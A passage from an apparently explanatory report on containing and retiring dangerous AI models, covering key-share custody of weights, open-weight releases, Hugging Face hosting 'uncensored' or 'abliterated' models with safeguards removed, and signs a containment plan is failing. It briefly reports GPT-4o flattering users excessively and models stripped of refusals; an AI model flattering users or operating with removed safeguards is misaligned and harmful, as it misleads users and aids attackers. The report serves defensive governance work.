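The key is most exposed when the holders use it to open the store, because they have to enter their shares into a machine that then has the whole key in its memory and could leak it. They should use a machine with no network connection, then encrypt the weights again with a new key and hand out new shares. The company should also change the key and shares whenever a holder leaves, and destroy the file encrypted with the old key. Otherwise, three former holders who kept their old shares could still open that file.

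### When the weights are already public

None of these procedures can recover a model whose weights the developer has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an April update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Many of those downloads are probably automatic or repeated, but if people kept even one in a thousand, there would be 3,000 more copies every month.

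A website that hosts models can still remove them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported for the news site Transformer in November 2026 that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. According to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, the model that Hugging Face removed in early October was a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The removed model's developer still had other versions on the site, including one said to refuse only 7.5% of harmful requests.

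The figure of 6,500 exaggerates the danger, because a label doesn't show how capable a model is. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing safeguards, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, though he has an interest in saying so. Security professionals use such models to look for flaws. But the single removal suggests that Hugging Face judged models more by how developers advertised them than by what the models could do. If so, a developer could keep a dangerous model on the site by describing it more discreetly.

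Taking down a download page is still worthwhile, because most people won't search for a copy elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers also replace a harmful model with a safer version, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. Ordinary users will probably switch, but a criminal who chose the old model for its hacking skill has no reason to. The developer should warn the people likely to be attacked. It should also keep its own copy of the weights, because it may need them to test defences, and deleting them wouldn't stop anyone else from using the model.

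### Signs that the plan is failing

If someone finds a copy that was not on the list, the list is incomplete, and erasing that copy does not fix the list. The company should find out who made the copy, when, and why both the records and the search missed it, then look for others made the same way. It should also report the discovery to anyone who relied on its earlier statement that the model was gone. Iraq lost the inspectors' trust partly because they kept finding things it had not yet admitted to.

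A review date that passes without a decision is another sign. Usually nobody has decided to keep the model indefinitely, but the person in charge has left or the meeting has been postponed, so the model stays under guard. The company can prevent this by making someone outside the company who holds a share of the key responsible for calling the review, with the right to tell the board if it doesn't happen.

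Access by exception is harder to recognise as a failure because each request may be reasonable. One team needs the model for an afternoon to check a result, and then another team asks for the same. The company should therefore use the log to count how often the store is opened for uses that are not on the permitted list. After the first such opening, it should either add that use to the list, with a named person and an end date, or refuse the next request of that kind. If staff open the store every week, the model is back in restricted use, and the company should guard it against theft as it would any other running model.
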